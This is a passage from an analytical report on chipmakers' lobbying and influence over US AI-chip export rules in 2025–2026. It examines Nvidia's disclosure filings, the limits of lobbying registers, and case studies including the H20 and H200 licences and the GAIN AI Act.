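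Chipmakers also have a stake in who buys their chips. If Nvidia sells Amazon chips that would otherwise have gone to China or to a ministry, it earns about as much this year but depends more on a customer that is designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Nvidia has taken on risk to avoid this. Under agreements worth $36 billion, it has promised to rent computing power from smaller cloud companies if they can't find other customers, so that these companies can buy its systems and serve start-ups, researchers and sovereign customers.

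Customers who start with CUDA tend to stay with Nvidia, so an early sale in a market is worth more than its price. In the example, if half of the 40 foreign buyers would have bought another chip once supply had grown, closure would cost a further $500,000, more than twice the immediate loss.

Closed markets also give rivals room to grow. Nvidia argues in the July filing that its exclusion from China helped competitors build communities of developers and customers "to challenge us worldwide". This is plausible within China, where Huawei's market share has come close to Nvidia's, but less so elsewhere, because Huawei accounted for only about 3% of the computing power that the leading designers shipped in late 2025. Since the Chinese government favoured domestic suppliers anyway, Huawei would probably have grown under looser American rules too, though perhaps more slowly.

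The objection means that Nvidia has far less at stake in next year's export rules. It has a much smaller effect on Nvidia's long-term stake, which depends on the chips that Chinese programmers or a ministry's engineers will be using in five years.

### Interests that differ between chipmakers

AMD is as eager as Nvidia to sell to China, and the January 2026 US rule covered AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200. The two companies differ more over public purchasing, although both want large orders. A government that buys whatever its programmers already know will usually buy from Nvidia, whereas AMD would benefit if governments asked for software that runs on any company's chips.

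Intel has sold few accelerators, so export rules on them affect it less. But unlike Nvidia and AMD, it manufactures chips itself, so it benefits from subsidies or tariffs that favour American factories. The US government also owns part of Intel, so officials who decide on those subsidies affect the value of the state's shares. This gives them a financial reason to help Intel even if it never asks. Their incentive resembles the structural power that Lindblom described, except that here the government is also an owner.

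American export controls both help and hurt Huawei. They keep Nvidia's best chips out of Huawei's home market. But the restrictions that Washington announced in August 2022 also covered equipment and technology for making certain chips, which hurts Huawei because it depends mainly on Chinese factories. Huawei would gain most if the United States kept blocking chips but allowed exports of chipmaking equipment, the opposite of what Nvidia would want. Huawei also gains when Beijing discourages purchases of American chips, whatever Washington does.

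Google has a stake in several kinds of rules. It uses most of its chips in its own data centres, so rules on shipping them abroad probably matter less to it than to Nvidia. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that could stop companies from providing cloud services to firms with Chinese parents, would directly affect Google's cloud business. A government's choice between building a data centre and renting space in one would also affect that business. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Google, Microsoft and Amazon competing to sell "sovereign" cloud services, with extra controls over where data is kept and who can read it. A country that rents from Google may never buy its own accelerators, while one that builds a data centre will probably fill it with Nvidia's. Google is also subject to rules on AI models because it develops them, and its position on those rules probably depends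 more on its models than on its chips.

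## What lobbying records show and what they leave out

Nvidia reported spending $1.25 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. The company was taking in about $12,000 in revenue a second that summer, enough to cover that spending in under two minutes. Cost clearly doesn't limit Nvidia's lobbying, and the total is one of the less informative parts of the filing.

### What the law makes companies report

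Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company must register if it employs lobbyists and spends more than a small amount on lobbying the federal government. Firms that lobby for paying clients register separately. Both must file quarterly reports, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Semiconductor Industry Association*. Each report gives total spending rounded to the nearest $10,000, the issues and bills lobbied on, the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names and past government jobs.

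Companies don't have to report which officials they met, when they met them, or whether they supported or opposed a bill. They also report their lobbying spending as a single total. ProPublica warns that this makes it difficult to work out what an organisation spent on a particular lobbying effort.

The Act's definitions leave out much more. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who calls a cabinet secretary every week but spends the rest of the time running the company need not be listed as a lobbyist. The Act covers contact with members of Congress, their staff, White House staff and political appointees, but not with most career civil servants. If an Nvidia engineer explains to a career licensing officer how fast a cluster of chips runs, the conversation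 isn't a lobbying contact under the Act, even if it settles a definition in an export rule. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics suggests looking for business influence in conversations like this one.

Companies can also choose how to calculate the total. For the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) used the tax code's definition of lobbying, listed on the form as Method C. This definition includes state lobbying and campaigns to win over the public, but covers fewer federal officials than the Act's definition. Two companies doing the same work could therefore report different amounts.

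### Nvidia's filing for the second quarter of 2026

On 18 July, Nvidia lobbyist Stewart Barber signed the company's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June. It divides Nvidia's lobbying into five areas, and the company reported contacting both houses of Congress about all of them.

| Area | Subjects | Executive bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Three named bills, the annual defence bill, export controls | Commerce, Treasury, National Security Council, National Economic Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
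| Energy | AI, quantum computing, energy | Energy, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Labour and antitrust | AI, competition policy, workforce, research | Commerce, National Economic Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Computer industry | Chip design and manufacture, AI | Commerce, National Security Council, National Economic Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
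| Defence | Chip design and manufacture, AI | Defense |

Nvidia named bills only under the trade heading: the Chip Security Act, which concerns location verification; the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block some chip sales; and the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns cloud services. Under the other four headings, it stated that no specific legislation was at issue. The filing is decent evidence that Nvidia's lobbying on legislation that quarter was mainly about export rules. It is no evidence that the company lobbied on any bill to regulate AI models, although "artificial intelligence" appears under all five headings and could cover almost anything.

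The Commerce Department consults the Defense, State and Energy departments on chip export licences. Nvidia reported no lobbying of those three on trade, and none of the State Department on any subject. It reported lobbying Commerce, the Treasury and three offices that work for the president on export controls. This pattern would fit a company that expected the White House to make the decision, but the lists of agencies could also leave out a lot, since they wouldn't include talks with career staff.

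Nvidia listed the same five people under every heading, so the filing doesn't show who handled what.

- Ned Finkle has no earlier government post to declare.
- Stewart Barber worked for the Republican senator Saxby Chambliss, then for the US Trade Representative and in the White House during Trump's first term.
- Zach Isakowitz was at the Treasury in the same years, then legislative director for Representative Michael McCaul until October 2023. McCaul had by then become chairman of the House committee that handles export controls.
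- Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for two Democrats in Congress and, until June 2025, for a member of the Federal Communications Commission.
- David Shahoulian was an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security in 2021, and before that chief counsel to a Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee.

Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, adds that Barber used to lobby for Intel and Isakowitz for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group. A team like this can get access to both parties. It also knows how bills and trade rules work, which is a legitimate reason to hire it. The filing does not show that any former colleague did Nvidia a favour.

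The first-quarter filing describes the trade work in the same words. A reader comparing the two reports could not tell whether Nvidia discussed different chips in winter and spring, or whether it changed its position on a bill.

### Spending since 2022

Nvidia had almost no lobbying operation until recently. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* dates its return to Washington to December 2022. According to *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (Zafar, 2025), Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each for a quarter's work in early 2024. It reported spending close to $1 million on lobbying in the same quarter a year later. The table combines these sources with Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) and others discussed below. Figures marked "about" are calculated from totals or growth rates.

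| Period | Nvidia | Others, for scale |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to end of 2023 | about $0.6 million | OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023 |
| 2024 | $0.64 million | Meta about $24.3 million; OpenAI about $1.8 million |
| 2025 | $4.97 million | Meta $26.29 million; OpenAI $2.99 million; Semiconductor Industry Association $1.8 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million | Anthropic about $1.6 million; OpenAI about $1.0 million |
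| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million | Meta nearly $6 million; Anthropic $1.97 million; OpenAI $1.2 million |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that AMD also spent more on lobbying in 2025, while Intel spent less. Intel was cutting costs everywhere, so its smaller lobbying budget doesn't necessarily mean it wanted less from the government. AMD's lobbying overlapped with Nvidia's. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025 AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act, American investment abroad and the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories.

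Nvidia's lobbying spending grew almost eightfold in 2025, when the government restricted exports of its H20 chip. The timing and the bills named in its filings suggest that the company was reacting to export controls. Its filing for the last quarter of 2025, as quoted by the data company Quiver Quantitative, listed the Chip Security Act and the defence bill. Nvidia added the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act in 2026.

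Published totals for the same company often disagree, even though they come from the same filings. For Nvidia's 2025 spending, Issue One gives $4.95 million and the Revolving Door Project (2026), a group critical of corporate influence, gives $4.97 million, apparently because Nvidia first reported $1.44 million for the fourth quarter and then $1.46 million, the amount in Quiver Quantitative's other notice. The gap for Alphabet is much larger. Issue One gives $16.62 million for 2025, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $13.10 million.

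*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, whereas Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added the income from these companies that outside lobbying firms disclose in their own reports. BGR Government Affairs, for example, reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025, and The Vogel Group reported $40,000 for the quarter before. But a company's own total is supposed to include what it pays such firms, so adding the two would count some money twice. The $7.5 million figure therefore doesn't belong in the table.

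### What spending measures

Anthropic outspent Nvidia on lobbying by more than half in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI came within $50,000 of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) treats this as a change in who has more influence. But spending seems a poor measure of influence, at least for export policy, where Nvidia's chief executive could reach the president by phone. By that measure, Anthropic would by then have had more influence than Nvidia, and Meta nearly five times as much as Nvidia.

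Lobbying spending mostly measures salaries and fees. A company introducing itself to a hundred congressional offices has to pay for a hundred meetings, while one whose product already worries or impresses the president can manage with a few calls. High spending can even be a sign of weakness. Nvidia's spending peaked at $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, when bills that threatened its exports were moving through Congress. Without those bills, the company would presumably have spent less and been no less powerful.

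The totals also combine money spent on opposing goals. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Axios found that Anthropic lobbied in 2025 on export controls and on the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American chip buyers priority over foreign ones. Anthropic has publicly supported tighter chip controls, so it probably spent part of its $1.97 million opposing what Nvidia wanted.

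Lobbying can also be measured by counting lobbyists instead of dollars. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025, up from 11% in 2020. But this method counts a lobbyist who listed AI once all year the same as one who worked on nothing else. The growth still matters for Nvidia, because nearly three times as many lobbyists were competing for officials' attention on AI in 2025 as in 2020.

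Nvidia accounted for less than 5% of the $109 million in tech industry lobbying reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026), although the headline names the company. Its spending growth was remarkable because it started from a low base.

### The $10.5 million lobbying effort

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort worth nearly $10.5 million to keep the industry able to sell technology to China. It was published on 1 December 2026, the day before Teter faced questions in Congress. Teter has long been on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, and CBS reported that he helped direct its lobbying as well as Nvidia's. Three sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day with senior officials,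 including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

*Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS report, puts 2025 spending at nearly $5 million by Nvidia and $1.8 million by the association, or about $6.8 million together. Of the association's spending, $250,000 went to outside firms. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) compared the CBS total with the filings and could not find $3.7 million of it.

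CBS may have counted eighteen months rather than a year. Nvidia spent another $2.54 million in the first half of 2026, and the association spent about $0.9 million if it kept up its 2025 rate. Adding both to the 2025 total gives $10.2 million, close to the $10.5 million CBS reported. CBS may also have included fees that outside firms reported separately. Either way, $10.5 million is more than twice Nvidia's annual spending.

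Even the part that matches the filings was not all spent on chip sales to China. Nvidia's $4.97 million also paid for work on energy, competition policy and the workforce, and the law doesn't require a breakdown by issue. The association has even wider interests. ProPublica's page on one of its outside engagements lists three lobbyists, two of whom were once tax counsel to the House committee that writes tax law, so some of the association's money has presumably gone to lobbying on taxes. The amount spent on exports to China is therefore less than the total, but the filings don't show how much less.

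CBS's report on Teter's role matters more than the total. Nvidia's policy statement, *Public Policy Engagement* (2025), lists four associations the company belonged to in the United States: the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council, TechNet and the National Governors Association. It adds that a seat on an association's board doesn't mean Nvidia agrees with the association's positions. That is fair, since a board has many members, but a former official of the semiconductor association told CBS, in Turner's summary, that Teter had co-opted the group to fight stricter controls. If so, senators who thought the association spoke for the whole industry were hearing largely from Nvidia.

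Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal* reports that the association urged leaders in both houses to remove Senator Jim Banks's export language from the defence bill. Nvidia had good reason to welcome that, but so did other members. Other American chip companies also sell to China, and would want a trade group to defend those sales whether or not Teter was on the board. Separating Nvidia's influence from theirs would require the board's minutes, or evidence that the association's position changed after Teter pushed for a change.

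Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an association's reports must name any organisation that gives it more than $5,000 a quarter for lobbying and actively helps to plan or control that lobbying. But the association need not name an organisation that its website already lists as a member, unless that member controls most of the lobbying. A listed member can therefore influence the lobbying without appearing in the reports. Sources call Teter an "aggressive attack dog", but that description doesn't show whether he gave Nvidia control of most of the lobbying or only some influence over it.

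### Contacts that never reach a filing

Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, is not among the five lobbyists in the second-quarter report. This doesn't show that Nvidia broke the law, because he may have spent less than a fifth of his time on lobbying. But if the CBS sources are right, the person at Nvidia who spoke most often to the commerce secretary does not appear in its main public record of lobbying. Turner also reports that the number of Nvidia's lobbyists grew from 4 in 2022 to 34. Most of the 34 must work for outside firms and appear in those firms' filings, so the public can look them up more easily than Teter.

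Teter gave his own account under oath on 2 December 2026. According to Evans (2026), in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*, he said a senior Commerce Department official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced American chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and worked their changes into a proposal for the government. Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, also reports that he discussed negotiations over export conditions.

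This is much more specific than anything in the filings. It involves a request, an official and a document, which tests of influence usually lack. Work like this would appear in Nvidia's report under a phrase such as "amendments to Export Administration Regulations", if it appeared at all. The Act exempts written information that an official has asked for, so a company that drafts terms at the government's invitation may not be lobbying in the legal sense. The ministry also approached the company here, which differs from the usual picture of a company pressing its demands on a reluctant ministry.

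Jensen Huang's contacts are better known, mostly through journalists and other people's remarks. Senator Mike Rounds told reporters that Huang had discussed the H20 and the more advanced Blackwell chips with lawmakers on 3 December 2025 (Reilly, *Nvidia's Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators*, 2025). Huang also sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, where, according to the Revolving Door Project, he can lobby Trump in person. The Act also exempts federal advisory committees, so lobbying reports need not include what he tells the president there.

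In April 2025 Huang went to a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a place cost $1 million. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported on 9 April that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner, but the licence requirement for the chip came that same day. No lobbying report would record this kind of access, though the dinner is weak evidence of influence, at least that week.

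Donations are easier to trace than conversations, but the records are scattered. A company can't give its own money to federal candidates, but it can set up a political action committee that passes on voluntary donations from employees. Nvidia's new committee has to report to the Federal Election Commission. Registered companies and lobbyists also file separate reports twice a year on certain political gifts, and Nvidia has promised to publish its own contributions twice a year. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes technology companies' donations to White House projects. These donations don't count as lobbying expenses.

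State lobbying is harder to follow. ICCR, a coalition of investors that files shareholder resolutions, points out that Nvidia lobbies states and that disclosure rules differ widely between them. One analysis of another company's filings found that 25 of 48 states didn't disclose the amounts. ICCR also objects that Nvidia doesn't publish its payments for lobbying to trade associations or non-profit "social welfare" groups. It says Nvidia's federal total excludes state lobbying. That may not be quite right, because Nvidia has used the tax code's broader definition of lobbying, but nobody outside the company could separate state from federal spending.

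All of these records can miss money given to think tanks, because a research grant is not a contact with an official and American think tanks don't have to name their donors. If a chipmaker paid for a study that recommended more national computing power, and a ministry quoted it, the lobbying reports would not record either. Some think tanks name their donors voluntarily, but those with more to hide are less likely to do so.

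### Are chipmakers missing from public registers?

In the United States, public lobbying registers include the chipmakers but largely omit their most important contacts with government. The records show that Nvidia lobbied on the Chip Security Act, but they don't show that its general counsel was passing draft terms between the Commerce Department and Chinese buyers. That emerged only through a congressional investigation.

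Other countries ask for different things, so a company can be prominent in one register and barely visible in the next without behaving differently.

| Register | Covers a company's own staff? | Spending | Meetings | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, above the thresholds | Quarterly, rounded | Agency only | Bills and topics |
| European Union | Yes | Yearly range | Published separately for many senior officials and members of parliament | Laws and topics of interest |
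| Germany | Yes | Yearly range | No list of individual meetings | Bills, topics and written position papers |
| United Kingdom | No, only hired consultants | No | Departments publish ministers' meetings | Brief subject of the meeting |
| Canada | Yes, if lobbying is a significant part of their work | No | Monthly reports with dates and officials' names | Topics |

A missing entry for Nvidia would mean different things in the British and Canadian lobbying registers. The British register covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client, so a chipmaker that lobbies only through its own employees can lawfully stay off it. Its absence would not be a sign of secrecy, and the lists of ministers' meetings are a better place to look. In Canada, registered lobbyists must report arranged meetings with ministers, so a missing report of one would be a real omission.

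Canadian and German records would also be more useful than American ones for testing influence. Canadian reports can give the date of a meeting and the official's name, which is evidence of access. German lobbyists must file the substantial written submissions they send to the federal government or parliament, so a reader can compare a company's requests with the final law. An American filing shows only that Nvidia talked to the Commerce Department about export controls sometime in a three-month period.

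The European register covers only lobbying of the EU's own institutions, but national governments write most national AI strategies and pay for many of the computers used for sovereign AI. If a supplier persuades a finance ministry to buy 10,000 accelerators, the register does not cover that lobbying, and the country's own rules determine whether the public can find out about it. Several EU members have no compulsory national lobbying register.

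## US chip export rules, 2025–2026: did lobbying change them?

US lobbying filings don't show what Nvidia told officials, but for chip exports other records partly make up for this, including dated rules, sworn testimony and the president's own account of haggling with Huang over a price. Between January 2025 and early December 2026, the US government made or nearly made ten decisions that mattered to Nvidia, and the company lost about as many as it won.

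### The AI Diffusion rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world. The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and about twenty others stayed mostly shut out. The roughly 120 countries in between faced a cap on their purchases for 2025 to 2027.

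BIS measured the ceiling in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Each country in the middle group had a ceiling of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The group included India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, the kind of buyers Nvidia hoped to sell sovereign AI to.

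Nvidia publicly opposed the rule on 13 January 2025, when Ned Finkle, one of the five lobbyists named in its later filings, published a statement calling it "unprecedented and misguided" and praising the first Trump administration's approach. Trump took office a week later. Huang met him at the White House on 31 January and was in Riyadh with him on 13 May, the day BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. AMD took much the same position. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee on 8 May that countries unable to get American technology would turn to someone else's.

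Nvidia had an interest in the rule's withdrawal, asked for it, had access to the administration and got everything it asked for, but the administration would very probably have withdrawn the rule anyway. Oracle and Microsoft had also attacked the rule, and the European Commission had objected to its treatment of some EU members. The new president, from the other party, had ordered a review of export controls on his first day. Companies had to comply from 15 May, so he had to decide by then. BIS gave two reasons for the withdrawal: the burden on companies and the damage to relations with countries placed in the second tier. Nvidia had complained about the first, but foreign governments could raise the second without its help.

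Nvidia had also lost the first round. The Biden administration knew that the industry hated the rule and published it anyway.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

A month before it dropped the Diffusion rule, the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip by requiring a licence. This was a clear defeat for Nvidia, coming despite the billions of dollars it stood to lose and Huang's recent dinner at the president's club. Officials told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The restriction also covered AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308, and AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on inventory and commitments.

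Huang spent the next three months arguing in public that the controls had failed and were giving the Chinese market to Huawei. He met Trump on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20. On 11 August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue in exchange for the licences and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15%.

Decision-makers rarely describe a company's effect on them so openly. Nvidia got its licences in exchange for a 15% payment, but its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that the company never paid it on the few H20s it shipped, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Evans adds that, according to Teter, no law required the payment.

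The main rival explanation is trade. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare earths, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 decision was part of the deal that got magnets moving again. Another decision supports his account. Earlier that month the United States had lifted new restrictions on chip design software, which helped the companies that sell the software but did little for Nvidia. One would expect such relief for other companies if trade talks were driving export policy.

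The trade talks explain less well why the H20 was among the concessions. Within three weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip's security, and the authorities then discouraged companies from buying it, which would be odd if they had bargained for it. Lutnick also said the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which is close to what Huang had been saying since the spring. A reasonable reading is that the trade talks made July a good time to loosen some controls, and that Huang's campaign made the H20 an obvious candidate.

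AMD got licences for the MI308 on the same terms as Nvidia, without a comparable lobbying campaign. Either AMD benefited from Nvidia's lobbying, or the government needed less persuading than Nvidia's admirers and critics think.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed it, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures that might not pass on their own.

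Nvidia would have lost few sales at first, because it could not sell its best chips to China anyway. But any licence it won later would have come with a legal condition, and Amazon and Microsoft, which reportedly supported the bill, would have had the first chance to buy chips meant for export. Nvidia said in September that the bill tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked leaders in both houses to remove Banks's export language from the defence bill. On 3 December Huang told reporters at the Capitol that the measure would hurt the United States even more than the Diffusion rule. The final text, released four days later, did not include it.

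Huang's visit probably didn't decide the matter, since press reports that negotiators would leave the measure out appeared the same day. If lobbying worked, it was the lobbying of the previous three months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says the White House backed that effort, which makes Nvidia's part hard to isolate. A president negotiating with Xi Jinping would want to keep his discretion over chip exports regardless of Nvidia's interests, and negotiators from his own party would be inclined to let him.

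Banks blamed Nvidia for the defeat of his proposal. At the December 2026 hearing, he told Huang that Nvidia had "hired dozens of lobbyists in this town to lobby against my bill" and had pressed him to abandon it. Huang did not recall the comment Banks had in mind. Banks had reason to blame a rich opponent, but he was also in a position to know who had lobbied him. His account, a dated request and an outcome reached without a recorded vote on the provision make this one of the better-supported cases of influence, though Nvidia needed an ally in the White House.

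### Blackwell refused, the H200 allowed

That same autumn Nvidia wanted to sell China a cut-down version of Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H200. Trump had publicly considered allowing it. He met Xi in South Korea at the end of October and said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, ABC News reported. According to the Wall Street Journal, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers had talked him out of raising it. Huang's access to Trump was evidently not enough to win approval when the president's staff were united against the sale.

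According to Evans' account of the testimony, Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200, believing that the older chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China. He met Trump at the White House on 3 December, with Teter present. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. On BIS's performance scale, an H20 scores about 2,400 and an H200 about 15,800. Until then, officials had generally refused licences for anything above 4,800.

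Nvidia stood to gain from H200 sales, and the request, the meeting and the matching decision came within a few days of each other. Evidence of lobbying influence is seldom much clearer than this. Trade talks also explain this decision less well than they explain the H20's return. The summit deal was already five weeks old, and its announced terms did not include the H200. Under that deal, China paused new rare-earth controls and Washington paused a rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Chinese government also held up purchases again, which suggests it did not see the decision as a concession it had won.

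The administration's desire for revenue is a better rival explanation. Teter testified that it wanted more money for the Treasury from H200 sales, and that Trump considered shares of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%. AsiaOne reports that Huang told Trump 25% would make the sales unviable, but Trump chose 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is presumably why the administration imposed the charge in January 2026 as the import tariff described earlier.

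Whether a 25% charge was unviable depends on what else Nvidia could have made with the same factory capacity. If the H200 earns Nvidia's usual margin of about 75%, the company would keep about $50 of every $100 in sales after the charge. That is a good profit unless the capacity could have gone to a chip for an American buyer, which may well have been Nvidia's position, as the earlier example of a chipmaker with fixed supply showed. Either way, Huang gained access to the market but did not persuade the president to lower the charge, as he had in August.

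### Who wrote the licence terms

BIS's rule of 15 January 2026 turned the announcement into policy. Under the rule, the bureau reviews applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the limit, though a much lower limit would have been enough to include the H200.

Details like this revealed the industry influence behind the truck limits in Texas. Here, though, they have an innocent explanation. Trump had said in December that AMD would get the same treatment as Nvidia, and officials told to allow a generation of chips would naturally set the limit to cover it. A letter from AMD proposing the figure would be much stronger evidence of its influence than the figure itself.

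The rule helped chipmakers but also restricted their sales to China. Exporters had to show that American buyers had enough supply, and they could ship to China at most half as many of any chip as they sold in the United States. This made a weaker version of the GAIN AI Act's requirements a licence condition, a month after Congress had dropped the Act.

The clearest evidence of a chipmaker shaping the details concerns the licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, asked Teter for help with their terms and wanted a single set for all of them. AsiaOne names ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the Chinese companies that received Teter's draft. Teter passed on their edits and joined a call with American agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

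One question was how closely to check the people who would use the chips. According to Evans' summary, Representative Ro Khanna asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, but said that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead the Chinese cloud companies to reject the terms. He was probably right, and a licensing office needs to know whether its rules will allow sales to go ahead, but its job was to decide whether those sales were safe.

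The chairmen of the two House committees that questioned him put it more harshly. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), they accuse Nvidia of "helping Chinese companies like Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips". That is a fair description of what Teter did, but it omits that the government asked him to do it. The government gave Nvidia and, through Nvidia, its buyers a part in writing the export licence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. By then, Nvidia seems to have had little need to persuade BIS.

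The final licences aren't public, so they can't be compared with Teter's draft to see how much of his text survived. The terms have mattered less than either side expected. Nvidia shipped few H200s before sales stopped. Teter knew of no checks inside China to confirm where the chips had gone, and could not remember whether the licences required any.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the H200 decision in December 2025 by introducing a bill against it, the AI OVERWATCH Act. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. A week earlier, the full House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the rental of chips located abroad, such as when a Chinese company rents them in a Malaysian data centre. Existing export rules cover chips that cross a border but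 mostly don't cover such rentals.

In July lawmakers added the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act (on tracking exported chips) and the MATCH Act (on chipmaking equipment) to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The Chinese government protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026), *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The same strategy of getting the White House to object so that negotiators would remove the text had worked against the GAIN AI Act.

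Conditions seemed good for another attempt. Trump was receiving Xi that month, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats held a news conference because they were worried about what he might concede. Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. In mid-October the provisions were not yet law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a bill that the full House had passed with one that had passed only a Senate committee.

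Then in November the press reported that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia's. American officials suspect the former executive of spying for China. Lawmakers told Reuters that the reports made chip legislation more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Within days House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the bills for the first time, giving the last approval needed.

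As Faisal describes the package, it would do the following:

- bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months;
- give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips;
- restrict Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which is the aim of the Remote Access Security Act, although that bill is not itself one of the three;
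- require tracking of exported chips, and restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

Neither house had voted on the final text by 4 December, and the president would still have to sign it. If it passes, it will be Nvidia's worst defeat of the period, though the immediate loss of sales would be modest. Nvidia cannot sell Blackwell chips to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, apart from older and weaker chips that brought in $2.4 billion last quarter. It would lose more from the limits on remote use, which could affect sales to data centres across Southeast Asia, and from the transfer of power to Congress. Since 2025 Nvidia has won its export cases by persuading the president and a few of his officials, and a statutory ban would prevent it from doing so for 18 months.

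Negotiators softened one part of the package. An earlier draft banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would let them do so with permission. The package has no obvious similar concession to Nvidia, except perhaps the 18-month limit.

The scandal was only one cause. The measures had been in the bill since July, and the House votes in January were lopsided. The scandal seems to have made it politically risky for anyone in the Senate or the White House to be seen removing the measures. This roughly fits Culpepper's argument that a business loses when the public starts to pay attention. The argument fits 2025 less well, when chip sales to China were already front-page news and Nvidia still won twice. The president's goodwill could apparently outweigh ordinary public hostility, but perhaps not the level it reached in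 November.

### Megaspeed and the December 2026 hearings

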